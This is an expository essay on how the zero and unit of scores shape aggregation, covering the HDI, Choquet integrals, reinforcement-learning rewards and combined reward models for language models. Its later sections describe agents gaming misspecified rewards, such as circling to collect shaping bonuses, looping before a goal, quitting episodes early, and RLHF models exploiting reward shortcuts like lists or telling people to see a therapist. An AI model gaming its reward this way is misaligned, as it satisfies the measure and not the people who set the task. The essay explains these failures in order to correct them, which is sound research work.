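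In one trial of an experiment, 32 people kept one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they kept the other hand in for 90 seconds, and the experimenter let the water warm to 15°C over the last 30. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one. Twenty-one participants had felt a clear drop in pain at the end of the longer trial, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 (no pain) to 14 (intolerable pain), and 17 of them chose to repeat it. The proposed explanation is that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its intensity at the peak and at the end, and hardly consider how long it lasted.

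We can call this choice a mistake only if we know where the neutral point is. A pain of 4.4 is better than 8.5 but worse than none, so the extra 30 seconds could only make the experience worse. If 4.4 had been on the pleasant side of neutral, choosing the longer trial could have been sensible. The pain scale rules this out because its zero is the absence of pain, and no participant described the last part as pleasant. If participants had instead rated comfort from 0 to 10 with no neutral point marked, we could not tell from the ratings whether the choice was a mistake.

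The third axiom is more controversial. A strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer, so the value of an afternoon seems to depend on what came before. Kahneman and his co-authors reply that the instant utility of the walk should already include this effect. *Back to Kahneman*, a 2024 article, argues that it may be hard to find experiences whose measurements capture everything relevant and that are fully independent of the others they might be combined with.

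### Multiplying the scores

Evaluators who don't want a high score to make up fully for a low one sometimes multiply scores instead of adding them. An option scoring 4.5 on each of two criteria then beats one scoring 2 and 8, by 20.25 to 16. If the evaluator adds 5 to every score, the uneven option wins by 91 to 90.25. Taking the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, gives the same ranking as multiplying in each case.

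The reversal follows from expanding the product:

(x + c)(y + c) = xy + c(x + y) + c²

The last term is the same for every option. As c grows, the ranking depends less on the product xy and more on the sum x + y, and the uneven option has the larger sum, 10 against 9. The two options tie when c is 4.25.

Multiplying all scores on one criterion by 10 multiplies every option's product by 10, so the ranking does not change. An evaluator who ranks options by product therefore needs to know the zero of each scale but not its range. For a weighted sum, she needs the range instead.

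When values are multiplied, a zero on one criterion makes the whole product zero, however well the option does on the others. Zero therefore has to mark a level so bad that nothing could compensate for it, rather than a neutral point, and every acceptable option has to lie above it. If the tenant set zero at her current flat, then another flat that was worse on both criteria, with values of −2 and −3, would get a product of +6 and appear attractive.

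### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) compares countries by their Human Development Index, or HDI, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. It first converts each into an index between two goalposts:

I = (actual value − lower goalpost) / (upper goalpost − lower goalpost)

According to *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018), the HDI was the arithmetic mean of its three indices before 2010 and has been their geometric mean since. *An Oddity in the Human Development Index* (Urzúa and Vilbert, 2024) says the geometric mean is meant to make the indices less substitutable for one another. In the geometric version set out in UNDP's *Technical notes* (2019), life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years and yearly income per person from $100 to $75,000, with income first converted to logarithms. The lower goalposts for schooling are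 zero years.

The HDI multiplies indices that are each zero at their lower goalpost, so the choice of lower goalpost can decide which country ranks higher. For example, two countries might have the same schooling, but people in the first live 60 years on average and earn $1,000, while people in the second live 50 years and earn $2,500. The second country has the higher HDI if the lower goalpost for life expectancy is 20 years, but the first does if it is 30. This is because the first country has a third more years above the goalpost than the second when the goalpost is 20 (40 years against 30), but half more when it is 30 (30 years against 20). Moving the upper goalpost for life expectancy or income would not affect the order, because it would multiply both countries' HDIs by the same number.

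In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2012) objects that the new formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that it values extra schooling at many times its economic return. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains how to measure the weight on longevity as the extra income needed to keep the HDI constant when life expectancy falls by one year. The table gives this amount for two invented countries, using the 2019 goalposts for both formulas.

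| Income that offsets one lost year of life | Poor country ($1,000, 60 years) | Rich country ($40,000, 80 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | $107 | $4,289 |
| Geometric mean | $61 | $4,275 |

Changing the formula barely affects the rich country, but it lowers the value of a year of life in the poor one by more than 40 percent. The poor country's income is close to the lower goalpost, so a small gain in income raises its income index by a large proportion. If the lower goalpost for income were $500 instead of $100, the $61 would fall to $18.

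Francisco Rodriguez defended the HDI in an online debate. According to Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodriguez held that trade-offs between life and income are irrelevant to the HDI and that it is incorrect even to calculate them. But Rodriguez also agreed that the old index was deficient because it assumed constant trade-offs, and Ravallion points out that these two claims are hard to reconcile. Ravallion seems to be right, since any formula that ranks a shorter-lived, richer country above a longer-lived, poorer one implies a trade-off between life and income, whether or not anyone calculates it.

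A better defence of the HDI is based on its rankings. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that the indices Ravallion prefers have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. It traces each fault to particular axioms and shows how to build an index without either fault.

### When losses count double

People often treat scores below neutral differently from scores above it, as Grabisch (2006), in *Aggregation on bipolar scales*, observes. A simple rule of this kind measures each score from neutral, doubles the losses, and adds everything up. Consider an option that scores 5 on both criteria and another that scores 2 and 9:

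| Neutral point | Option (5, 5) | Option (2, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
| 5 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −6 + 4 = −2 |
| 8 | −6 − 6 = −12 | −12 + 1 = −11 |

When the neutral point is 2, neither option has any losses, so the rule is a plain sum and the uneven option ranks higher. When it is 5, only the uneven option has a loss, and doubling that loss ranks the even option higher. When it is 8, both options consist mostly of losses, and the uneven option ranks higher again. The even option ranks higher only if the neutral point is between 3 and 7. An evaluator who uses this rule therefore needs to know roughly where the neutral point is, though often not its exact value.

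### The Choquet integral

A weighted sum can't represent some preferences that depend on how criteria combine. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, describe a person who would rather have 0.4 on both of two criteria than 1 on one and 0 on the other, and who doesn't care which criterion has the 1. A weighted sum must therefore give each criterion a weight of 0.5. The balanced option then scores 0.4 and the other two score 0.5, which reverses the person's preference.

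The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, solves this by giving weights to groups of criteria as well. Here the two criteria together have a weight of 1, and either one alone has 0.3. A full set of such weights is known as a capacity. With this capacity, an option that scores 2 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 gets its total as follows:

1. The lowest score is 2, so the option has at least 2 points on both criteria. These count with the weight of the pair: 2 × 1 = 2.
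2. Beyond that, it has 7 more points on the second criterion alone: 7 × 0.3 = 2.1.
3. The total is 4.1.

The option that scores 5 on both criteria gets an overall score of 5 and wins. If each criterion alone had a weight of 0, step 2 would add nothing and the rule would rank every option by its worst score.

The total of 4.1 can also be written as the average score, 5.5, minus a penalty of 0.2 for each of the 7 points between the two scores. Grabisch and Labreuche give a general formula of this form for capacities in which criteria interact only in pairs. Moving the zero by the same amount on both criteria changes every average equally and leaves the gaps unchanged, so the ranking stays the same. This follows from two properties that characterise the Choquet integral, according to Greco and Rindone's *Bipolar Fuzzy Integrals* (2012). An option with the same score on every criterion has that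 score as its total, and adding two sets of scores adds their totals if both sets put the criteria in the same order.

Adding a constant to only one criterion can change the ranking, because it changes the gap between each option's two scores. If the evaluator adds 4 to every score on the first criterion, the options become (9, 5) and (6, 9). Their totals are 6.2 and 6.9, so the option that used to lose now wins. In a weighted sum, the same change would not affect the ranking.

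### Gains and losses in the Choquet integral

If 5 is neutral, the two original options become (0, 0) and (−3, 4). The two standard ways to extend the Choquet integral to negative scores rank these options in opposite orders.

The asymmetric form is calculated as before. The lowest score, −3, counts in full, and the 7 points from −3 to 4 count at 0.3, for a total of −3 + 2.1 = −0.9. This is 5 less than the earlier total of 4.1, so the balanced option still wins by 0.9, as it would with any neutral point.

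The symmetric form evaluates gains and losses separately, then subtracts the losses from the gains. The gain of 4 on one criterion counts as 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, the loss of 3 on the other counts as 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the total is +0.3. The uneven option therefore beats the balanced one, which has a total of 0. But if the neutral point were 2, the options would be (0, 7) and (3, 3), with totals of 2.1 and 3, and the balanced option would win. An evaluator who uses the symmetric form therefore has to know the neutral point.

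The asymmetric form suits people for whom one bad score can spoil an option, because it gives a loss on a single criterion a weight of 0.7. In the symmetric form that weight is 0.3, the same as for a gain, which suits people who treat gains and losses alike. Cumulative prospect theory covers both cases by allowing separate capacities for gains and losses.

All three assume that an evaluator can assess the gains without looking at the losses. Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Bi-capacities Part I*, drop this assumption. They ask for the value of every combination in which some criteria are fully good, some fully bad and the rest neutral, and call the resulting list of values a bi-capacity. Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Bi-capacities Part II*, explain how to calculate a total from it, by taking the scores in order of their distance from neutral. The option (−3, 4) is at least 3 points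 from neutral on both criteria, and 1 point further on the second:

total = 3 · v(second good, first bad) + 1 · v(second good, first neutral)

Suppose the last value is 0.3, as before. If good and bad cancel exactly, v(second good, first bad) is 0 and the total is 0.3, as in the symmetric form. If v(second good, first bad) is −0.4, the total is −0.9, as in the asymmetric form. An evaluator who thinks the right value is between these can choose −0.2, which gives a total of −0.3.

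Grabisch and Labreuche show why someone might need this freedom with the example of a school director who judges students by their marks in mathematics, statistics and languages. Zero represents the level the director aspires to.

| Student | Mathematics | Statistics | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | −3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| C | −1 | 6 | −3 |
| D | −1 | 5 | −2 |

Among students who are good at mathematics, the director cares more about languages, so prefers B to A. Among those who are bad at it, the director cares more about statistics and prefers C to D. No weighted sum can represent both preferences, because each pair differs by one point in statistics and one point in languages. The asymmetric form and cumulative prospect theory cannot represent them either, but a bi-capacity can.

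Here the neutral point changes the ranking directly. If the director lowered the standard in mathematics by five points, C and D would have marks of 4 and count as good at mathematics, so D would overtake C.

No bi-capacity matches the director's rule for all marks. Suppose the standard fell by only two points, giving C and D a 1 in mathematics. They would again count as good at it, and the director would prefer D, but any bi-capacity that ranks the original four students correctly would still put C first. No continuous rule made of linear pieces can avoid this problem entirely, because students just above and just below zero in mathematics, with the same other marks, must get almost the same total. Languages therefore can't suddenly become more important than statistics at zero. The two researchers suggest that when mathematics is the mark closest to neutral, whether it is good or bad matters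 little to the director.

Bi-capacities also require many more judgments than ordinary capacities. With n criteria there are 3ⁿ combinations of good, bad and neutral, so ten criteria need 59,049 judgments instead of 1,024.

### Levels that have to match

To find an option's lowest score, an evaluator has to compare its scores on different criteria. Timonin (2015) points out in *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* that this can mean comparing a car's colour with its fuel consumption. A weighted sum requires only comparable units, but the Choquet integral also requires comparable levels, meaning that a 5 for speed must be as satisfying as a 5 for comfort.

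| Rule | Same constant added to every score | Constant added to one criterion only | What the evaluator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, fixed criteria | Order unchanged | Order unchanged | Ranges |
| Sum over varying numbers of items | Can change | – | Neutral point |
| Product or geometric mean | Can change | Can change | Zero of each scale |
| Sum with losses doubled | Can change | Can change | Neutral points and ranges |
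| Choquet integral, asymmetric form included | Order unchanged | Can change | Matching levels |
| Symmetric form, cumulative prospect theory, bi-capacities | Can change | Can change | Neutral points and matching levels |

One way to match the levels is to ask for the neutral and good reference levels described in the previous section. For a bi-capacity, Grabisch and Labreuche add a third level on each criterion that is as bad as the good level is good.

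Timonin shows that an analyst can sometimes infer from a buyer's preferences which levels of two criteria match. With the capacity used above, a point on the criterion with the lower score is worth 0.7 and a point on the other is worth 0.3. If a car's speed gradually improves while its comfort stays the same, the rate at which the buyer would trade one for the other changes abruptly when speed overtakes comfort, which is where the two levels match. Timonin proves that, for two criteria, preferences satisfying his axioms determine the matching levels in this way unless an additive rule also fits those preferences. A buyer with additive preferences trades speed for comfort at the same rate throughout, so the analyst can't tell from her choices which levels match, but doesn't need to know this to rank the cars for her.

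## What the zero and the unit of a reward do in training

The car buyer scores each finished option once. In reinforcement learning, a system acts step by step and can receive a reward after every step, so each score becomes part of a running sum. The zero and the unit of the reward therefore affect what the system learns, even if there is only one kind of reward.

The system, or agent, acts according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game of chess. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, and training looks for the policy with the highest average return. Later rewards often count for less. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the return in this way, which comes to

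G = r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and δ, the discount factor, is below 1. Setting δ to 1 gives the plain sum.

### When a constant changes the best behaviour

If all episodes last T steps, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds cT to every undiscounted return, so the best policy stays the same. But if the agent's actions affect when the episode ends, longer episodes include the constant more times, so adding it can change which policy is best.

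For example, an agent can reach a goal worth 1 in either 3 steps or 10. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Added reward per step | Return in 3 steps | Return in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

A small penalty per step makes a shorter route to the goal better, and a small bonus per step makes a longer one better. With the bonus, an agent that can walk in circles does best by never reaching the goal, because its return then grows without limit.

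Discounting limits this effect. An agent that reaches the goal gives up all later bonuses, which are worth δc/(1 − δ) at that moment. If δ is 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 per step is worth 0.9 in total, so reaching the goal is still slightly better. If δ is 0.99, any bonus above about 0.01 per step makes staying away better.

No rewards arrive after an episode ends, so stopping has a value of zero. The zero of a per-step reward is therefore a neutral point in the presence-or-absence sense. Continuing is better than stopping if the remaining steps have positive rewards, and worse if they have negative rewards.

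*DERAIL* (2020), a set of test tasks for learning algorithms, isolates this effect. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that wrongly assigns a negative reward to every state will do well on the second version without learning anything about the task.

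The effect also distorts imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's behaviour. In one common method, a second network estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent gets a higher reward when D is higher. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, compare two standard formulas for this reward. The first, −log(1 − D), is never negative. They show that an agent can then get more reward by following the expert until just before the goal and looping there, if the discount factor is above about 0.62. The second, log D, is never positive, so agents learn to end the episode as quickly as possible. In one of their test worlds, opening any of four doors ended the episode, although only the red door counted as success. In the simplest worlds, where only reaching the goal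 ended the episode, agents with the negative reward succeeded even when D was fixed at 0.5 and so contained no information about the expert.

Jena and his co-authors propose log D − log(1 − D) instead, and call it a neutral reward function. It is zero when D is 0.5, positive when an action looks more like the expert's, and negative when it looks less like the expert's. It outperformed the earlier methods in worlds with several possible endings, but they tested only five small grid worlds, with three runs per setting. The formula doesn't remove the problem entirely, because an agent early in training whose every action looks unlike the expert's gets a negative reward at each step and could still gain by quitting early.

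Many engineers use the effect deliberately. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots to move using human motion, adds a constant survival reward at every step to discourage early endings. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) argues that earlier work underemphasised the danger of combining early endings with negative rewards, and recommends either a survival bonus or a penalty for ending early. The right sign for the reward depends on whether an ending indicates success or failure. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses negative rewards for a landing task, where an ending generally indicates success. It uses positive rewards for two fixed-length tasks, where it describes the choice as arbitrary.

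### Potential-based shaping

If the only reward is at a distant goal, an agent may wander for a long time before finding it. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called shaping. Shaping can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an agent learning to ride a bicycle that went in circles to collect the extra reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

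F = δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of n steps, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once. After discounting, the extra rewards add up to

δⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If every final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so shaping can't make one policy overtake another. The potential-based form is also necessary, since any other extra reward changes the best policy in some environment.

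In the example with two routes, suppose the potential is −0.1 for each step remaining to the goal, and rewards aren't discounted. Each step along the short route then earns 0.1, for a total of 0.3. On the long route, the first step takes the agent from 3 steps away to 9, assuming it can't turn back, and earns −0.6. The other nine steps earn 0.1 each, so the total is again 0.3. Both routes now return 1.3. The cyclist would gain nothing by circling, because each lap starts and ends at the same potential.

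With discounting, even a constant bonus can take this form if the last step has a larger reward. Giving every state except the final one a potential of −c/(1 − δ) adds a reward of c at each ordinary step and c/(1 − δ) at the last. If c is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, the last step adds 1, which is worth as much as receiving 0.1 at every step forever, so the bonus gives an agent no reason to delay the ending. The usual survival bonus prolongs episodes because it leaves out this final reward.

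The requirement that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when an episode ends in a state with nonzero potential, the term δⁿΦ(sₙ) remains and can change the best policy. If engineers meet the requirement, shaping affects only how the agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial value estimates include the potential. The potential thus acts as an initial guess about which states are promising, and experience can correct it.

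### What comparisons leave open

An engineer can write down a reward for reaching a goal, but hardly for giving a good answer to a question. Developers of language models therefore often train a reward model on people's comparisons. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and produces a number r(x, y). In the logarithmic form that reward models use, the Bradley-Terry probability that someone prefers answer y₁ to y₂ is

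σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent probability that the higher-scored option is preferred, and a difference of 2 to 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the preferences people expressed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute utility.

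People compare answers to the same prompt, so the data don't determine where the reward's zero lies for each prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any amount C(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Two poems might score 3 and 1, while two answers to a programming question score 103 and 101. The comparisons don't imply that the worse program is better than the better poem, or that any of the four answers is good.

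The missing constant causes more trouble when an agent adds up learned rewards over many steps. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider rewards learned from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change how well the model fits the comparisons, but it can change whether ending an episode is desirable. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be one reason researchers often force all episodes to have the same length.

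Knox and colleagues recommend that the clips people compare include steps after the end of an episode, with a reward of zero, so that the comparisons give some information about where zero lies. This partly corrected the learned rewards. They also compared two ways of using the learned numbers: adding them up as rewards, or taking the action with the highest number at each step. Adding a constant to every number doesn't affect the second method. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. In 73 of those 75, Knox and colleagues could predict which method would do better from whether the agent could earn a positive total by going around a loop and whether the best behaviour in that world ended the episode.

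Comparisons can in principle determine the zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare stretches of behaviour of any length, including a single step against no step, unlimited data fix the reward of every possible step. The tenant made this kind of comparison when she weighed a garden against no garden. The proof assumes that people's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with a known unit. If people never made mistakes, their comparisons would still reveal which steps are worth more than nothing, but in some environments not by how much.

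With language models, the whole answer usually counts as a single action. The model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but receives no reward until the last token. C(x) therefore enters the return once per answer, whatever its length. If a developer instead rewarded every turn of a conversation and added up the rewards, episode length would matter again, because a positive constant would favour longer conversations.

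### Reward models trained on ratings

Ratings of individual answers do constrain the constant added to a prompt's scores. In the HelpSteer dataset, annotators rated the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 4. If a reward model learns to predict these ratings, adding 100 to its scores for one prompt makes its predictions wrong by 100. The model's zero now means the lowest rating on the scale, so a predicted rating of 1.5 doesn't show whether the answer is better than no answer.

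Researchers still build such models. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains one on labels from 1 to 4 that reflect how users responded to answers in real conversations. An answer ranks higher if the user engaged positively with it than if the user corrected an error in it. The training method uses the order of the labels without assuming equal steps between them. Even the worst label is above zero.

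Yes-or-no ratings can give the zero a more useful meaning. Wang and colleagues consider a reward model trained on answers labeled good or bad. Its reward is the logarithm of the odds that an answer is good, so it is zero when both labels are equally likely. Whether that is the right dividing line depends on what the raters meant by "good".

The constant matters when a developer selects answers across prompts, for example to build a training set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained small reward models on groups of four rated answers to the same prompt. Some models had to match each group's average rating and the differences within it, others only the differences. Each model then picked the top 30 percent of answers to 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the models trained on the averages picked answers rated 0.118 points higher on average, but they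 ordered slightly fewer pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly (75.3 percent against 76.1 percent).

Their results for publicly released reward models are more surprising. From each score, they subtracted the average score of other answers to the same prompt, which removes C(x). This lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six of the main models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, though it should have helped if C(x) were only noise. The two largest losses were for models trained on comparisons. Comparisons don't determine C(x), but a network's scores still include some value for it, and that value is evidently related to how good the answers to a prompt tend to be.

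A model's score is still a poor guide to whether an answer is good enough. In a later version of the dataset, average human ratings were nearly the same across prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the six models' scores. Three of these models had been trained on ratings. For five of the six, a score cutoff that kept 30 percent of answers in part of the first dataset kept 46 to 60 percent in the later one.

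### What the unit does

When developers train a language model on a reward, they usually add a penalty for departing from the starting policy π₀. For a given prompt, the new policy π then maximises

Σ π(y) r(x, y) − γ Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This requires r(x, y) − γ log[π(y) / π₀(y)] to have the same value k for every answer. Solving for π gives π(y) = π₀(y) · exp[(r(x, y) − k) / γ]. Since k only ensures that the probabilities add up to 1, the best policy is

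π* ∝ π₀ exp(r/γ)

Only the ratio r/γ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Adding C(x) multiplies every answer's term by the same factor, exp(C(x)/γ), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The table shows both effects for a model that starts out giving a careful answer 10 percent of the time and a hasty one 90 percent.

| Reward for careful answer | Reward for hasty answer | γ | Share of careful answers at the optimum |
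|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 45% |
| 103 | 101 | 1 | 45% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 86% |

Because of the penalty, the unit determines how far training moves the model. Without the penalty, the optimum would give all the probability to the answer with the highest reward, whatever the unit.

For a reward model trained on comparisons, that unit comes from how consistently people agree on which answer is better. If γ is 1, the formula multiplies the odds of one answer over another by the odds that people prefer it. Suppose 99 percent of people prefer an answer with neater headings, while 75 percent prefer one without a serious error, because the error is hard to spot. Training then multiplies the odds of the neater answer by 99 and the odds of the correct one by 3, although the error matters far more than the headings.

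### Clipping and other nonlinear changes

Engineers have also changed the unit by clipping, which replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. DeepMind did this in the mid-2010s so that it could use the same settings to train agents on Atari games with very different scores. Clipping keeps the zero but removes differences in size between the rewards it cuts to the same value. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost 200, but both become 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the ghost.

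Later agents were trained on the game's unmodified score, so eating a ghost was still worth more than eating a pellet, but their networks represented returns differently. Some rescaled returns using their running average and spread. Others trained the network to predict a compressed version of the return, close to a square root for large returns, and reversed the compression when calculating the training targets.

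With a reward model trained on comparisons, clipping also makes the result of training depend on the arbitrary constant C(x). Rewards of 3 and 1 for the careful and hasty answers would both become 1 after clipping, and the model would still give careful answers only 10 percent of the time. The same comparisons fit rewards of 2 and 0 equally well, which clipping turns into 1 and 0, raising the share of careful answers to 23 percent. They also fit rewards of 1 and −1, which clipping leaves unchanged, and the share is then 45 percent.

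Wang and colleagues observe that the same happens with any nonlinear transformation f. The optimum depends on the difference f(r₁ + C) − f(r₂ + C), which is unaffected by C for every pair of rewards only if f is a straight line. A developer who wants a curved transformation therefore has to fix the zero for each prompt before applying it. Wang and colleagues subtract the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt, which contains the same C(x), and then apply a log-sigmoid curve.

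## Combining rewards so that one failure is not offset

A log-sigmoid curve also changes the result of adding several rewards together. In a plain weighted sum, a high enough helpfulness score can offset a low harmlessness score. Suppose someone asks how to combine two cleaning products, and the developer scores answers on helpfulness and harmlessness, where 0 on each scale means just good enough. One answer explains the chemistry well but includes a recipe for poisonous gas, another gives brief, sound advice, and a third is a refusal.

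| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Sum with harmlessness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer | 5 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Sound answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Refusal | −2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

All three have the same sum. Doubling the weight on harmlessness puts the dangerous answer last, but it puts the refusal first, because the refusal's unnecessary extra harmlessness also counts double. Even with the larger weight, a dangerous answer with a helpfulness of 10 would score 4 and beat the sound answer.

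The developer wants a one-point gain in harmlessness to count for a lot when an answer is dangerous and for little when it is safe. A fixed weight can't do both, so the weight has to change with the harmlessness score, and someone has to decide which score separates acceptable from unacceptable answers.

Two projects from 2023 scored safety separately from helpfulness. Meta trained Llama 2 with a reward model for each, and used the safety score alone for risky prompts and whenever that score fell below a threshold. Safe RLHF trained a cost model in which zero separates safe answers from harmful ones, then maximised helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below zero. Because that limit applies to the average, very safe answers to some prompts can still offset harmful answers to others.

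### The probability of being good on every criterion

Wang and colleagues derive their curve from a goal. They want a model that behaves like the starting model, except that its answers are good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of answer y among the starting model's good answers is proportional to

π₀(y) · p(good | y)

Training on a reward u with a KL penalty of strength γ leads to π* ∝ π₀ exp(u/γ), as in the previous section. If γ is 1, this matches the goal when

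u(y) = log p(good | y)

(Other values of γ raise the probability to the power 1/γ.)

The developer still has to define "good". For a reward model trained on comparisons, Wang and colleagues call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that as σ(r − r^ref), where r^ref is the reward of the reference answer. With several criteria, the goal becomes an answer that is good on all of them. If the verdicts on the criteria are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

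u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ^ref)

The developer still adds numbers, but the total is now the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every criterion.

An example from the paper compares two answers on criteria A and B. An answer's reward, measured from the reference, is the log odds that it is good.

| | Even answer | Uneven answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being good on A | 0.90 | 0.45 |
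| Probability of being good on B | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sum of raw rewards | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 |
| Probability of being good on both | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The raw sums tie, so training on them doesn't change the relative odds of the two answers from those in the starting model. Training on the transformed sum multiplies the odds of the even answer over the uneven one by about 1.8. The transformation also breaks the tie among the three answers about cleaning products. With references at 0, the sound answer has a 53 percent probability of being good on both criteria, the refusal 12 percent and the dangerous answer 5 percent.

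The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which is the probability that the answer is not good. For the dangerous answer, the slope is 0.95 on harmlessness and 0.007 on helpfulness, so making that answer more helpful adds almost nothing to the combined reward. The curve equals −0.69 at the reference and never rises above 0, so helpfulness beyond the reference adds at most 0.69, while a shortfall in harmlessness can subtract any amount.

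Helpfulness can still offset harm among answers that fail on both criteria, because the curve is almost straight well below the reference. Suppose one answer falls short by 5 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and another falls short by 1 on helpfulness and 4 on harmlessness. The second is more harmful but gets the higher total, −5.3 against −6.3.

The same bend weakens the incentive to raise scores that are already very high. If one answer beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent, training on raw rewards multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by 10, while training on transformed rewards multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart, so the factor of 10 would mostly amplify noise.

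The independence assumption applies to verdicts on a given answer to a given prompt. Knowing that a judge found the answer helpful should not change the probability that she finds it harmless. The assumption can hold even if helpful answers are more harmful in general. It is needed because separate reward models give only the probability that an answer is good on each criterion. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being good on each of two criteria, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 40 to 70 percent, and assuming independence makes it 49 percent. Overlapping criteria violate the assumption. A developer who rewards answers for being accurate and for containing no false statements counts each error twice, which gives accuracy about twice the influence of any other criterion.

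### Choosing the reference

In their experiments with a single reward, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness, because a refusal is harmless enough. A refusal isn't helpful, so for helpfulness they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of the rewards as the reference.

When they combined the two rewards, they lowered the reference values because few answers would exceed high ones on both criteria. To pick the best of several sampled answers, they set each reference to the starting model's median score on that criterion. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile.

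This method uses references instead of weights to set the balance between rewards. If a developer lowers the reference for helpfulness, more answers exceed it, and training concentrates on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues chose their references based partly on the weights that had worked best for the plain weighted sum: equal weights for picking the best sample, and a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness for reinforcement learning.

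However, a refusal is harmless whatever else the model might have answered, whereas a median answer is only as harmless as the starting model's usual answers to that prompt. If the starting model gives dangerous instructions nine times out of ten, an answer can score above the median and still be dangerous.

The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and reward models with 220 million parameters, trained on a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When only one reward was used, models trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on the raw reward at every distance from the starting model, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2. The transformation also reduced two shortcuts. Models trained on raw rewards tended to turn answers into lists, which the helpfulness reward favoured, and to tell people to see a therapist,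 doctor or lawyer, which the harmlessness reward favoured.

Wang and colleagues tried nine sets of weights for the plain sum of the rewards and kept the best. They counted an answer as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both criteria. The transformed sum did better, both at picking the best of up to 191 samples and in reinforcement learning. It was already ahead when training had changed the model only slightly. Models rarely exploit errors in the reward at that stage, so the researchers attribute that part of the gain to the requirement that an answer be good on both criteria. With more training, the plain sum's results got worse and the gap widened.

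The test somewhat favours the transformed sum. In the sampling experiment, success means beating the same medians that define "good" in the reward. The evaluator also learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may share some of their mistakes.

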